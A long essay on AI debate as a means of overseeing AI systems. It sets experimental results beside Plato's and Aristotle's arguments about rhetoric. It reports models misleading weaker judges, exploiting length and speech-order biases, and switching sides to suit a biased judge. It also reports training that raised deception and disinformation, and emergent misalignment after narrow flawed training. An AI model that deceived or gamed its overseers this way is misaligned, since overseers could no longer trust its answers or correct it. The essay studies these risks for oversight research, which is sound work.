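Before reading a debate, judges chose the right statement 41.3% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, because the false general belief misled people more than the true one helped them. Carro and colleagues wrote each false statement to fit the false general belief. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, will naturally doubt that anyone banned them. Before the debate, 61.7% of judges with the true belief chose the right statement, compared with 20% of those with the false belief. The 41.3% is the average of the two groups and depends on how the researchers balanced them, so it does not measure what the public knows.

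The labels are also open to question. A judge who doubted that 3D printing had yet produced human organs was marked wrong, even though printed hearts and kidneys fit for transplant are still a research goal. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that no experts checked the statements.

### How much the figures support

The improvement among judges who read a debate is probably real. Nineteen of the 92 switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. If switches in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time. The researchers ran many tests, which made a lucky result more likely. After they corrected for this, the figure rose to 2.8%, still below the conventional 5% threshold.

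It is less certain that the judges ended up better than a coin toss. They gave 53 right answers out of 92, about one and a half standard errors above half, which chance could easily produce. Judges who started with the false belief improved from 20% to 44% correct, so more than half were still wrong. After correction, neither that improvement nor the smaller one among judges who started with the true belief is significant on its own.

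The comparison with consultancy is also weaker than it first appears, because 60% of judges in the consultancy group started with the true general belief, compared with about half in the debate group. Final accuracy was 48.8% with consultancy and 57.6% with debate, a difference of only about 1.2 standard errors. The changes in accuracy differ more clearly, by 19 points or about two standard errors, before any correction for multiple tests.

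Consultancy raised the judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. Plato's orator similarly leaves listeners more convinced without teaching them anything. Debate raised the judges' confidence less, from 58 to 68, and also made them more accurate.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, because judges who answered a different question on the same subject finished with similar accuracy. But their interval for the difference runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, which is too wide to show whether it does.

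Judges' existing beliefs also misled them in earlier experiments. Michael and colleagues ran debates between people and found that the dishonest debater had exploited a judge's false intuition in 29% of the wrong verdicts. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. Professional training may not help much, since Liu and colleagues cite research showing that even trained judges cling to the first figure they hear and make statistical errors.

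### Juries of three

Voting produced the highest accuracy, but the voters never met. Carro and colleagues formed the 72 groups afterwards, each from three people who had read the same debate in different experiments. This is reasonable because voters do not need to meet, and it avoids any pressure to agree. The weighted vote, which counted more confident judges more heavily, was correct for two more groups than the simple majority, too few to show that weighting helps.

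In the three experiments that supplied the voters, about 59% of people were right after reading the debate. Condorcet's theorem predicts that a majority of three independent jurors with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time, and the simple majority was right 62.5% of the time. Most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the vote.

After the debate, a group's simple majority was right 83% of the time if most members had begun with the true general belief, and 42% of the time if most had begun with the false one. Both kinds of group had improved, but here too voting could not reliably correct an error that most members had shared at the start.

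Discussion did no better. People who talked in an online chat room for three to ten minutes after reading a debate went from 63.0% right to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Athenian jurors voted without deliberating, and this evidence suggests that discussion might not have helped them much. The finding is more of a problem for Aristotle's feast analogy, which assumes that people can combine what each has noticed. But everyone in a group had read the same short debate, so they may have had few different observations to share.

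### AI judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to eight AI models. In one version, the models judged without special instructions. In another, the researchers told each model to answer as someone who held the false general belief, because most models already knew the facts. Both columns below show the percentage correct before and after the debate.

| Judge | No assigned belief | Told to hold the false belief |
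|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 6.1 → 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 3.5 → 20.2 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.8 | 17.7 → 26.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 78.9 | 13.1 → 8.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 → 90.4 | 16.7 → 5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 → 62.8 | 25.2 → 32.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 → 47.5 | 11.3 → 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2 → 58.6 | 44.7 → 13.5 |

When judges were not assigned a belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and only Gemma got significantly worse. Models that already knew the answer had little to gain from a debate, and a convincing argument for the false side could mislead them. Carro and colleagues think that debate helps most when it gives a judge information it lacks. This fits the large gains of AI judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments, where judges could not read the story being debated, although people still judged better than AI models under every procedure.

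The results for models with an assigned belief are harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Qwen became less accurate after hearing the other side. But their instructions were to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds only if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false answer may have been playing its assigned role, whereas the people actually held their beliefs. The table therefore does not show that AI judges are more stubborn than people.

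The small models' losses depended heavily on the order of the speeches. With no assigned belief, Llama was right 83% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%. Averaging the two orders cancels this preference for the first speech, but the judge still rewards the wrong side in many individual debates.

A judge seems to need some minimum ability before debate helps, and the three small models may fall below it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces the idea of a minimum to Irving and Askell. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that a judge can also be too close in ability to the debaters to benefit, as Sonnet 4 may have been. This idea would explain their results, but they did not systematically vary the gap between judge and debaters, and the five larger models do not fit it neatly.

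The researchers also formed panels of judges from three or seven copies of Sonnet 4, some with the true belief and some with the false one. Debate followed by voting raised accuracy by at most three or four points, which was not significant, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. When the copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, but the researchers counted as wrong the 4% of panels that never agreed, which may explain much of the fall.

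Mixed panels offer some support for Voudouris and his co-authors. Seven-judge panels drawn from five different models were right 58% of the time after the debate and 64% after discussing it, while panels of identical copies got slightly worse. The mixed panels also differed in the personas the researchers assigned, such as a religion or a political party, so it is unclear whether the different models or the personas helped. And because the researchers assigned the statements, the debaters could not search for claims that would fool a whole panel, the worst case that Voudouris and his co-authors consider crucial.

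### Expert or crowd

On these questions, AI judges resemble Plato's expert in what they know. The five larger models chose the right statement 85–93% of the time before any debate, while people were right about half the time. But Plato also expects an expert to hold on to what he knows. In the *Meno* (97d–98a), Socrates compares true beliefs to the statues of Daedalus, which run away unless someone ties them down, and says we tie a belief down by working out why it is true. Gemma was right 72% of the time before the debates and 48% afterwards, and it lost most of its right answers when the true side spoke second. A judge that understood why its answers were right would not have given them up because the order of the speeches changed.

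A panel of copies also lacks the advantage Aristotle saw in a crowd, whose members each contribute something different. Sonnet 4's copies also resembled the public in Plato's *Republic*, whose loud praise and blame sweep the individual along. When three copies discussed a debate, a judge who disagreed with the other two changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Judges in the minority gave up a right answer slightly more often than a wrong one, though the difference was not significant.

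The closest match in Plato may be the craftsmen whom Socrates questions in the *Apology* (22c–e). They knew many things that he did not, but because they were good at their crafts, they thought they were wise about other important matters too. Among people who had read a debate, those who were more confident were more often right. Those who reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. Copies of Sonnet 4 with the false belief were instead more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so a vote weighted by confidence would have given their mistakes extra weight. Gemma's confidence barely changed. In one test, the researchers adjusted its internal activity to imitate people likely to know the science, such as an astronomer or a physicist. Its accuracy fell from 62% before the debates to 28% afterwards, but it reported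 a confidence of about 94 both times.

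## Speakers who argue either side

Any judge, whether an expert or a crowd, can weigh only the arguments the speakers supply. In many AI debates, the experimenter tells each speaker which answer to defend, and one of the two answers is false. A model that trains in both roles therefore spends about half its time arguing as well as it can for a false answer. Greek and Roman writers argued about whether such practice does harm, and whether a speaker can persuade well without knowing or caring what is true.

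### Boxing lessons

After boasting that an orator can defeat any expert in front of a crowd, Gorgias himself raises the problem of misuse (456c–457c). He says pupils should use rhetoric as they would any other competitive skill. A man who has learned to box should not hit everyone he meets. If he beats his parents, Gorgias argues, the city has no reason to hate or exile his trainer, who taught him to use his strength justly, against enemies and wrongdoers. In the same way, if an orator uses his skill to do wrong, people should punish him and not his teacher.

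Barney thinks this defence fails completely. Boxing pupils hardly ever beat their parents, which is probably why nobody blames their trainers, but people abuse rhetoric so often that Gorgias has to answer the complaint before anyone makes it. He also never mentions doing anything to ensure that his pupils behave justly. At most, he claims that the skill gives them no new reason to do wrong. Barney replies with a case from the *Republic* (331c). If a friend lends you weapons and then goes mad, returning them gives him no new motive, but it is still unjust. She compares the speech to the hurried warning at the end of a car commercial, because moments earlier Gorgias was promising his listeners that they would have doctors as their slaves.

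Socrates replies (460a–461b) by asking whether pupils need to know what is just. Gorgias supposes that a pupil who happens not to know will learn it from him. Socrates then argues that a man who has learned building is a builder and a man who has learned music is a musician, so a man who has learned justice is just. He adds that a just man never wants to act unjustly, so no orator would misuse rhetoric, though Gorgias has already said that some do.

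The step from learning justice to being just looks weak, since a man can know that he owes money and still not repay it. Polus complains that Gorgias agreed only because he was ashamed to say that he does not teach justice. Barney gives a better reason for him to agree. His defence depends on having grounds to expect his pupils to use his teaching well, and he has none if pupils who understand justice may easily act unjustly anyway.

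Aristotle reused the defence in a broader form, arguing that every good except virtue, including strength, health, wealth and the art of command, can do great harm in the wrong hands (1355a38–b7). Barney calls this an effective answer to an objection that Plato did not make. Plato objected that rhetoric is by nature a counterfeit, so misleading people is its normal use, whereas nobody thinks illness is the normal result of strength.

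Gorgias could at least say that his pupils' families and city had already formed their characters. An AI developer cannot make this excuse as easily, because training shapes what a model tends to do as well as what it can do.

### Knowing the truth in order to mislead

In the *Phaedrus*, Plato gives a different reason why a speaker needs the truth. Phaedrus has heard that an orator need only learn what the crowd will think just. Socrates answers that even a speaker who wants to deceive must know the truth (261a–262c). A skilled speaker can make the same action seem just to his listeners today and unjust tomorrow. People confuse things more easily when they differ only slightly, so he leads his listeners to the opposite view in small steps, each much like the one before. To choose the steps, he must know exactly how things resemble each other and how they differ, which requires knowing what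 each of them is.

An advocate who wants jurors to see a theft as a loan might begin with a man who borrows his brother's cloak with permission, then move to one who forgets to ask, and then to one who would have asked if his brother had been at home. If the advocate did not know where borrowing ends, he would not know which differences to hide, and might mislead himself.

Socrates' argument is plausible for a speaker who plans his deception, but people can also learn what misleads an audience by trial and error. Plato would call this a knack, not an art. The distinction offers little protection to someone training an AI model, because training rewards whatever works. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic won by writing longer and longer replies, because the judge favoured length. Socrates' argument also shows that knowing the truth is useful to a liar, which is a reason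 to worry about debaters that know far more than their judge.

Socrates then says that a real art of speaking would also require understanding the soul, as medicine requires understanding the body (270b–272b). The speaker must work out what kinds of soul and speech there are, and explain why a certain kind of speech persuades one kind of soul and fails with another. He must then recognize these types in the people he meets, and know when to speak, when to keep quiet and when to be brief. An orator facing 501 jurors could hardly do this. A model that trains against one frozen judge through thousands of debates is much better placed to do it, because it has only one listener to study.

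### A matter of choice

Aristotle advised speakers to practise arguing both sides, but not to actually persuade people of both, because it is wrong to persuade people of what is bad (1355a). He also says that the sophist and the honest reasoner have the same ability and differ in what they choose to do (1355b). In dialectic, Greek called the man who chooses to deceive a "sophist" and the man who has the skill a "dialectician", but in rhetoric it used the single word *rhētōr* for both.

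On this view, skill alone is no evidence about a speaker's intentions. Rorty (2011) concludes in *Aristotle on the Virtues of Rhetoric* that mastering persuasion does not teach a speaker what is true or what is best for his audience. He also needs practical wisdom. She notes that some brilliant speakers, such as the Athenian politician Cleon, were thoroughly untrustworthy.

Quintilian, who taught rhetoric in Rome in the first century AD, tried to close this gap by definition. In the last book of his *Institutio Oratoria* (XII.1) he describes the orator as a good man skilled in speaking, a phrase he credits to the Roman statesman Cato the Elder. Aristotle's proof from character only requires the speaker to seem trustworthy in the speech, but Quintilian requires him to be so. He even says that nobody can be an orator without being good. Among his reasons are that vice leaves the mind no room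 for such a demanding study and that a bad man's words sometimes sound insincere. Both are doubtful as generalizations about speakers, and refusing to call Cleon an orator does not make an assembly that listens to him any safer.

Quintilian's good man may also argue a false case. If someone is rightly accused of plotting against a tyrant, Quintilian expects the orator to defend him with falsehoods. He also thinks pupils should practise speaking for bad causes because it helps them expose such speeches, and he cites Carneades as a man who spoke for bad causes without becoming unjust.

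### Carneades in Rome

In 155 BC Athens sent three philosophers to ask the Roman Senate to cancel a fine of 500 talents for plundering the town of Oropus. One was Carneades, head of the school Plato had founded, which by then taught that nothing can be known for certain. According to the usual story, he gave a public speech in praise of justice and the next day argued against it with equal force.

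Lactantius, a Christian writer of the early fourth century, reports Carneades's case against justice. Carneades argued that laws differ from one people to another, so there is no natural justice. To be just, the Romans would have to return everything they had taken and go back to living in huts. A man who tells buyers that his house is unhealthy is honest but a fool. Lactantius says Carneades wanted to show that the defenders of justice had no secure arguments, and did not despise justice itself.

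Young Romans flocked to hear Carneades, and Cato disapproved. Plutarch says Cato urged the Senate to settle the embassy's business quickly, so that the philosophers could return to their schools and young Romans could go back to listening to their laws and magistrates. According to Pliny the Elder, Cato wanted the philosophers gone because it was hard to tell where the truth lay when Carneades was arguing.

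Cato had a point, because if one man can make both sides equally convincing, his listeners learn nothing from how convinced they feel. But they could still learn from the arguments, for instance that a familiar defence of justice has a flaw. The order of the speeches was a separate problem, since nobody answered the second one. Cicero corrected this in his dialogue the *Republic*, in which one character presents Carneades' case against justice and another then replies.

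The embassy certainly took place, but Carneades may not have given the two speeches. Polybius, a Greek historian living in Rome at the time, compared the three philosophers' speaking styles, but the later author who preserves his remark mentions no speeches for and against justice, and neither do Plutarch and Pliny. The story appears in writers later than Cicero's *Republic*, which Cicero wrote about a century after the embassy and which Lactantius used. Six years after writing it, Cicero told his friend Atticus in a letter that he thought the embassy had concerned Oropus but was not certain. It would also have been odd for an envoy seeking a favour to tell the Romans that their empire was stolen. Some historians therefore suspect that the two speeches came from Cicero's dialogue. Cato's complaint does not depend on them, because Pliny's version is about how Carneades argued in general.

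### Losing faith in argument

Cato worried about the audience, but Plato worried about what arguing both sides does to the speakers. In the *Phaedo* (89d–90c), on the day of his death, Socrates warns his friends against coming to hate argument, which he says happens in the same way as coming to hate people. Someone who is repeatedly deceived by people he trusted completely, often close friends, decides that nobody is honest. Similarly, someone who repeatedly accepts arguments and later finds them false may come to distrust all argument. Socrates says that those who spend their time on arguments for and against end up thinking they are the wisest of all, because they alone have seen that nothing is sound and that everything goes back and forth like the current in the Euripus, a strait where the tide keeps reversing. He thinks they should blame their own lack of skill instead of argument.

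The *Republic* (537e–539d) describes how this damages behaviour. Socrates imagines a boy who grows up in a rich family and discovers that he is adopted. He stops respecting his adoptive parents but cannot find his real ones, so he turns to the flatterers around him. Young people are in the same position when someone refutes what they learned about justice and they have nothing better to put in its place. They also enjoy refuting others, like puppies that tear at whoever comes near. Socrates would keep them away from such argument until they are past thirty.

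Victory Briefs' *Words of Wisdom 2*, a blog post about competitive school debating, discusses Plato's warning but describes a different danger. After about a decade in debate, its author can win arguments with friends at church whether or not he is right, and he fears that this protects him from people wiser than he is. He also notices how well he can excuse things he once thought were wrong. As he describes it, he has become too good at defending what suits him, whereas Plato's young people stop believing anything. One person's account cannot show how common either problem is, but it suggests that the harm may be hard for the debater to notice.

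### Assigned sides and chosen sides

In the 2018 debate proposal, the agents choose their own answers. Experimenters usually assign the answers instead, to guarantee that the judge hears a false answer defended on every question. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) examined what changes when the speaker chooses. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and consultant. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

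They reused their existing debates for this comparison. They asked the model each question directly, counted its answer as its choice, and treated the debater on that side as the "protagonist". They did the same with consultancy. The model chose the correct answer on 88% of questions about a text the judge could not see, 84% of questions where everyone had the same information, and 71% of questions that included images.

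Judges mostly accepted the answer a lone consultant had chosen, whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges were somewhat less accurate if that answer was right and much more accurate if it was wrong. Debate did not improve accuracy overall. On the questions about a hidden text, judges were more accurate with a consultant, because the consultant was right 88% of the time and judges usually agreed with it. But a judge that agrees with everything also rewards every mistake, so Kenton and colleagues consider debate the safer source of a training signal.

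Their comparison also shows a problem with assigning sides. A consultant that must defend a random answer is wrong half the time, often on easy questions. A consultant that chooses its answer is wrong less often, but it tends to make its mistakes on harder questions, and judges caught fewer of them. An experiment that uses only assigned sides may therefore make judges look better at spotting errors than they would be in training. The experiment itself did not train the models, but their developers had already trained them to be honest, which may have made them poor advocates for falsehoods.

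In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a language model to argue both sides of every question. The debater was Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had fine-tuned on human verdicts. The questions concerned short stories that only the debaters could read. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. The researchers continued the debate to the end from each one, scored each speech by the judge's final confidence in that side, and trained the model to favour the higher-scoring one. In each of two rounds of training they used 1,252 questions and had the model defend the right answer and the wrong one equally often.

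Over training, the model's win rate in debates against its other versions rose from 31% to 67%. On 433 test questions, judges were four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the untrained ones. A consultant trained in the same way went from convincing its judge 36% of the time to 50%, but the judge's accuracy did not improve. The researchers also compared debate with two further arrangements in which the judge saw the consultant's speeches for both answers.

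| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy, averaged over all stages of training |
|---|---|
| One consultant's speeches for one answer | 68% |
| Speeches for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Speeches for both answers together, with neither side answering the other | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Judges did nine points better with a debate than with a single consultant, and seven of those points came from hearing both cases, before either side had replied to the other. Carneades' audience was in roughly the same position if the account is true, since it heard two full cases from the same speaker and no rebuttal. Cato thought this hid the truth, but hearing both cases helped these judges. The comparison is limited because the judges could not read the stories being debated and each case gave them new quotations, whereas the Romans already had opinions about justice.

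Practice on both sides also changed how the debaters argued. By the end they quoted 96% more of the story than at the start, while the consultants quoted about 70% less, although this fall was barely statistically significant. The debaters' methods worked almost equally well on another judge not used in training. The correlation between their win rates with the two judges was 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. In the terms of the *Phaedrus*, the debaters had learned something that persuades more generally than the consultants' knowledge of one particular soul. This fits Aristotle's reason for practising both sides, which is that a speaker who has to win from either position gains from knowing the material.

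### Arguing against a measured belief

All the debaters that Kenton and colleagues tested in 2024 were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer. This may be because there is more to say for a true answer, or because a model argues better for the answer it would have given anyway. These explanations are hard to separate on questions with known answers, because a capable model usually gives the correct one.

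Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tried to isolate each model's own view by using questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. Their four debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each model 300 questions, five times each and again in different words, and counted a consistent answer as the model's belief. They kept the 145 questions on which all four models were consistent. They acknowledge that consistency is a relatively weak standard for belief.

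Next they told each model that its goal was to convince a judge, described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the model's earlier answer, and asked which side it wanted to defend. In one example, the model had put professional duty above revenge, and they described the judge as a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. Models abandoned their earlier answers far more often after reading such a description than when they knew nothing about the judge. Claude and Gemini switched more when they would face no opponent, and the two OpenAI models switched more when they would face one, so facing an opponent did not reliably make models keep their earlier answers. The models resemble an orator who reads the crowd before deciding what to think. But they were following an instruction to win, so their switching is weak evidence of dishonesty.

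The actual judge in the debates was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model told to be objective and given no personality. Only the debaters read the descriptions, so the experiment does not show whether siding with a biased judge helps a debater win. It does show that all four models won more often when they defended their earlier answers than when they argued against them.

Arguments against a model's own view lost more often, but on the whole GPT-5 preferred them. The researchers gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments that one model had written about the same question, one for its earlier answer and one against. GPT-5 tended to rate the argument against as clearer, more relevant and better supported with evidence. The arguments for the model's own view were slightly less aggressive.

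Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes people more effort and produces longer, more elaborate stories, which may seem better, but they doubt that this applies to AI. A simpler explanation is that the judge already agreed with the debaters. In simultaneous debates, Haiku chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing, and the researchers conclude that its prior beliefs played a substantial part. Many of the questions also have an obvious answer, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications he doesn't have. If Haiku thinks he should not, a debater defending that answer will usually win, whether or not the debater believes it.

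The researchers take the result as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The support is weak, because they measured the debaters' beliefs but not the judge's. A better test would use questions that the judge and the debater had answered differently beforehand. If the debater still did better when arguing its own view, its belief would be a more likely explanation than the judge's.

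### Honesty after the debate

A model that practises defending false answers might also mislead people who ask it ordinary questions. Lawyers defend clients they think are guilty without lying to their families, so the skill does not have to affect behaviour elsewhere. But in other kinds of training, narrow practice on flawed answers can produce bad behaviour on unrelated tasks, which *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) calls "emergent misalignment". *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that several models trained on insecure code, wrong medical advice or mistaken mathematics became more dishonest and deceptive on separate tests, and that subtle errors often did as much harm as severe ones. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* reports that such examples were enough to cause the problem when they made up 1% of the training data.

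If these findings applied directly to debate, training in which half of the speeches defend false answers would be alarming. They may not apply, because a model trained on wrong medical advice learns to give false answers to someone who wants a true one. A debater is openly told to argue for a particular side, so the model may learn to do this only when told to. This needs testing, since rewards often override instructions. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation, even when the models were told to stay truthful. These effects appeared in the tasks the models had trained for, so the study shows that competition can make a speaker less truthful, but not that the effect spreads to other tasks.

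The debate experiments don't settle whether training a model to argue either side affects its honesty outside debate. Arnesen and colleagues trained models to argue both sides, but their main text reports no test of honesty outside debate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) and Carro and colleagues (2025) trained no models, and the 2026 training experiment left deception to later work.

The missing experiment is simple. Researchers could train one copy of a model to argue assigned sides, another to argue sides it chooses, and a third with no opponent, then ask all three ordinary questions that the original model answered consistently. Changed answers would be the damage Plato feared, while confident answers that contradict the model's private reasoning would be closer to what the school debater described. If the original model misled people on 2% of questions, researchers would need to ask each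 version about 1,100 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4%.

Until someone does this, there is a case for using assigned sides in experiments but not in training. Experimenters need them to see how the judge handles a false answer, but training does not. However, the critic in the 2026 experiment was free to agree and learned not to, because agreeing earned it nothing. Letting a debater choose its side therefore helps only if it doesn't lose reward by choosing the truth.

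## Debates about right and wrong

Letting a debater choose the true side helps only if one side is true and somebody can find out which. The experiments that measured judges' accuracy all used questions with known answers, such as the digit in an image or the culprit in a story. Moral questions have no answer key, and people who know every fact of a case may still disagree about what is right.

### Disputes that end by measuring

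In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates meets a man who is prosecuting his own father for murder and asks him what sort of disagreement turns people into enemies (7b–d). He says people settle disputes about number by arithmetic, about size by measuring, and about weight by weighing. The disputes that they cannot settle, and that make them angry, are about right and wrong, noble and disgraceful, good and bad.

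In the *Phaedrus* (263a–b) Plato makes a similar distinction between words. Everyone understands the same thing by "iron" or "silver", but we disagree about "justice" and "goodness", with each other and with ourselves. Phaedrus agrees that people are easier to deceive about the disputed words, and that rhetoric has more power with them.

The contrast is a little too sharp, because factual disputes can also last for centuries when nobody has the right instrument. Astronomers argued about whether the Earth moves long before anyone could measure the tiny yearly shift in the stars' positions that its motion causes. But both sides knew such a shift would count as evidence, whereas people in a moral dispute often can't agree on what would settle it.

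In Plato's *Protagoras* (356d–357b), Socrates suggests that if the good is pleasure, an art of measuring pleasures and pains would save our lives, because it would correct for the way near things look larger than distant ones. But this only moves the dispute to whether pleasure is the good. In the *Gorgias*, Callicles says that it is, and Socrates says that it isn't.

Some parts of a moral dispute can still be checked. Socrates points out to Euthyphro (8b–e) that nobody in court argues that a wrongdoer should go unpunished. Litigants argue about who did wrong, what he did and when, and evidence can settle much of that. Euthyphro's own case is harder because nobody disputes the main facts, only whether his father did wrong. A labourer killed a man, Euthyphro's father tied him up and sent for advice on what to do with him, and the labourer died of his bonds before the answer came. Euthyphro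 says he could make his father's guilt clear to the judges if they would listen, and Socrates replies that they will listen if they think he speaks well.

### A doctor's lie

Irving and colleagues hoped that a debate would narrow to a point the judge could settle. Suppose a patient needs an operation and asks her doctor whether it could kill her. About three patients in a hundred die from it. The doctor expects her to panic and refuse if he tells her this, and without the operation she will probably die within a year. Alice argues that he may tell her there is no danger, and Bob disagrees. At each step they take up a point they still dispute.

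| Step | Point in dispute | Kind of question | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would she refuse if she knew the risk? | Factual | Records of similar patients, though nobody can run her case both ways |
| 2 | Would refusing shorten her life? | Factual | Survival figures |
| 3 | Could the doctor calm her without lying? | Factual | Trying it first |
| 4 | Would she be grateful for the lie if she found out later? | Factual, about her values | Asking patients who discovered such a lie |
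| 5 | If she would be grateful, may he take the decision out of her hands by deceiving her? | Moral | No measurement |

The first four questions are difficult, but two doctors who disagreed about them could say what evidence would change their minds. Even these steps contain moral assumptions. Step 2 matters only if a longer life counts most, and a patient might prefer a few months at home. Step 4 matters only if later gratitude can justify a lie.

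The debaters can continue past the fifth step. Bob might say that it is wrong for a bank to lie to a nervous customer about the risks of a loan, even if the loan would do him good. If the judge agrees, Alice has to find a relevant difference between the bank and the doctor. She might say that the customer can find another lender, while the patient may have no other chance to live. Each comparison replaces one moral judgment with another, ideally one the judge is surer of.

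This is progress, but unlike the prime-counting debate, which ended with a number that anyone could test, this one ends with the judge's conviction that an act is wrong. A developer cannot count the judge's errors on such questions, so cannot estimate the truth advantage. If the judge thinks that doctors know best, Alice will win more often, and training will teach the debaters to defer to doctors, while the developer sees only a rising win rate. If there is no fact about whether the lie is wrong, a truth advantage has no meaning, and the most a developer could want is the verdict that the judge would reach after hearing the best arguments on both sides.

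### One witness against many

Plato and Aristotle had no outside check on moral questions either, but they describe some possible substitutes. One is Socrates' elenchus, his method of refuting people using beliefs they already hold. The fullest example is his conversation with Polus.

Socrates says that doing wrong is the greatest of evils, and that a man who kills unjustly is wretched. Polus first appeals to what everybody thinks, and gives the example of Archelaus, who had seized the throne of Macedonia. Archelaus got his uncle and cousin drunk, drove them away by night and murdered them. He then drowned his brother, who was about seven, in a well, and told the boy's mother that he had fallen in while chasing a goose. Polus remarks sarcastically that Archelaus must be the most miserable man in Macedonia.

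Plato has Socrates reply that people refute each other this way in court, by calling a crowd of respectable witnesses (471e–472c). Socrates admits that almost everyone in Athens would testify for Polus, including the whole family of Pericles, but he thinks such testimony is worthless for finding the truth, since false witnesses can overwhelm an innocent man. The only witness he wants is Polus himself. Socrates adds that a wrongdoer is even more wretched if he escapes punishment. Polus responds by describing a failed conspirator who is racked, blinded and burned alive, and asks whether this man is happier than one who succeeds and becomes a tyrant. Socrates says that neither is happy and the successful one is worse off, and accuses Polus of trying to frighten him. Polus laughs, and Socrates asks whether laughter is another kind of refutation. When Polus tells him to ask anyone present, Socrates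 says he takes the vote only of the person he is talking to.

Socrates goes further here than in the *Laches*, where he preferred one expert to a majority. He now disregards the reputation of the witnesses as well as their number, and gives the only vote to his opponent. The method therefore cannot work on a crowd. Dow (2024), in *What Is True Rhetoric in Plato's Gorgias?*, argues that Socrates rejects speaking to juries and assemblies altogether, whatever the speaker's motives, and that the "true politics" he later praises is his own practice of philosophical conversation. Readers disagreed about this even in antiquity. Cicero and Aristotle thought that Socrates rejected public speaking, while Olympiodorus, a late Platonist, thought that he defended a purified version of it. If Dow is right, well-meaning debaters would not be enough to satisfy Socrates. He would also want to question the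 judge, because a judge who silently reads a transcript, whether AI or human, is still in the juror's position.

### How Socrates refutes Polus

Polus holds that suffering wrong is worse than doing it, but that doing it is "fouler", Lamb's translation of a Greek word that also means "ugly" and "shameful". An editor's note to an online excerpt, *Gorgias (excerpt)*, explains that "evil" in this dialogue means harm to the agent. Polus already grants that injustice is morally bad, and Socrates has to show that it is bad for the person who commits it. He does so in these steps (474c–475e):

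1. We call bodies, sounds, laws and studies fair because they are pleasant, beneficial or both.
2. Foul things are therefore foul because they are painful, harmful or both.
3. Doing wrong is fouler than suffering it, so it must be more painful, more harmful or both.
4. People who do wrong are not in more pain than people who suffer it.
5. Doing wrong must therefore be more harmful.
6. Nobody would choose what is both more harmful and fouler, so Polus himself would rather suffer wrong than do it.

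Socrates then turns to punishment (476a–479e), arguing that an effect matches the action that causes it, so someone who cuts deeply leaves a deep cut. A judge who punishes justly therefore gives the wrongdoer something just. Just things are fair, so by the earlier definition the punishment must be pleasant or beneficial. It clearly isn't pleasant, and Socrates says it benefits the soul. Polus agrees that injustice is fouler than poverty or disease, and since it hurts less than they do, it must do more harm. A court cures injustice as a doctor cures disease, and Archelaus is like a sick man who avoids treatment out of a childish fear of the knife.

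Polus concedes that Socrates has proved his view. Socrates concludes that rhetoric has hardly any use, except to help a guilty man accuse himself and his family so that they are punished sooner. Polus finds this extraordinary, but admits that it may agree with what they said before.

The first step is the weakest. In it, Socrates says that a beautiful body gives pleasure to those who look at it, but in the fourth step he compares only the wrongdoer's pain with the victim's. Perhaps wrongdoing is foul because it pains those who see it or hear about it, as Polus's story about the boy in the well does. Gregory Vlastos, a leading twentieth-century scholar of Socrates, made this objection in "Was Polus Refuted?" (1967). The word "harmful" is similarly ambiguous. A murder could do more harm overall because it harms the victim's family and the city, even if the murderer prospers. Polus never asks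 whose pain or harm Socrates means.

### Which belief is false?

Even if every step were valid, Socrates would have shown only that four of Polus's beliefs cannot all be true: that suffering wrong is worse than doing it, that doing wrong is fouler, that foul things are foul because they are painful or harmful, and that wrongdoers do not suffer more pain than their victims. Polus gives up the first. Callicles rejects the second, and many modern readers would reject the third. In "The Socratic Elenchus" (1983), Vlastos called this the problem of the elenchus. Socrates claims to have proved his opponent's thesis false, but he has only shown that it conflicts with premises he did not argue for.

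Invented probabilities illustrate the difficulty. Suppose Polus starts out 90% sure of his thesis, 90% sure that doing wrong is fouler, 90% sure about the pain, and only 60% sure of the definition of "foul", which he has just heard. He treats the four as independent, then learns that at least one is false. The probability that his thesis is false rises from 10% to about 18%, and that the definition is false from 40% to about 71%. On these numbers, a careful Polus would have kept his thesis and rejected the definition.

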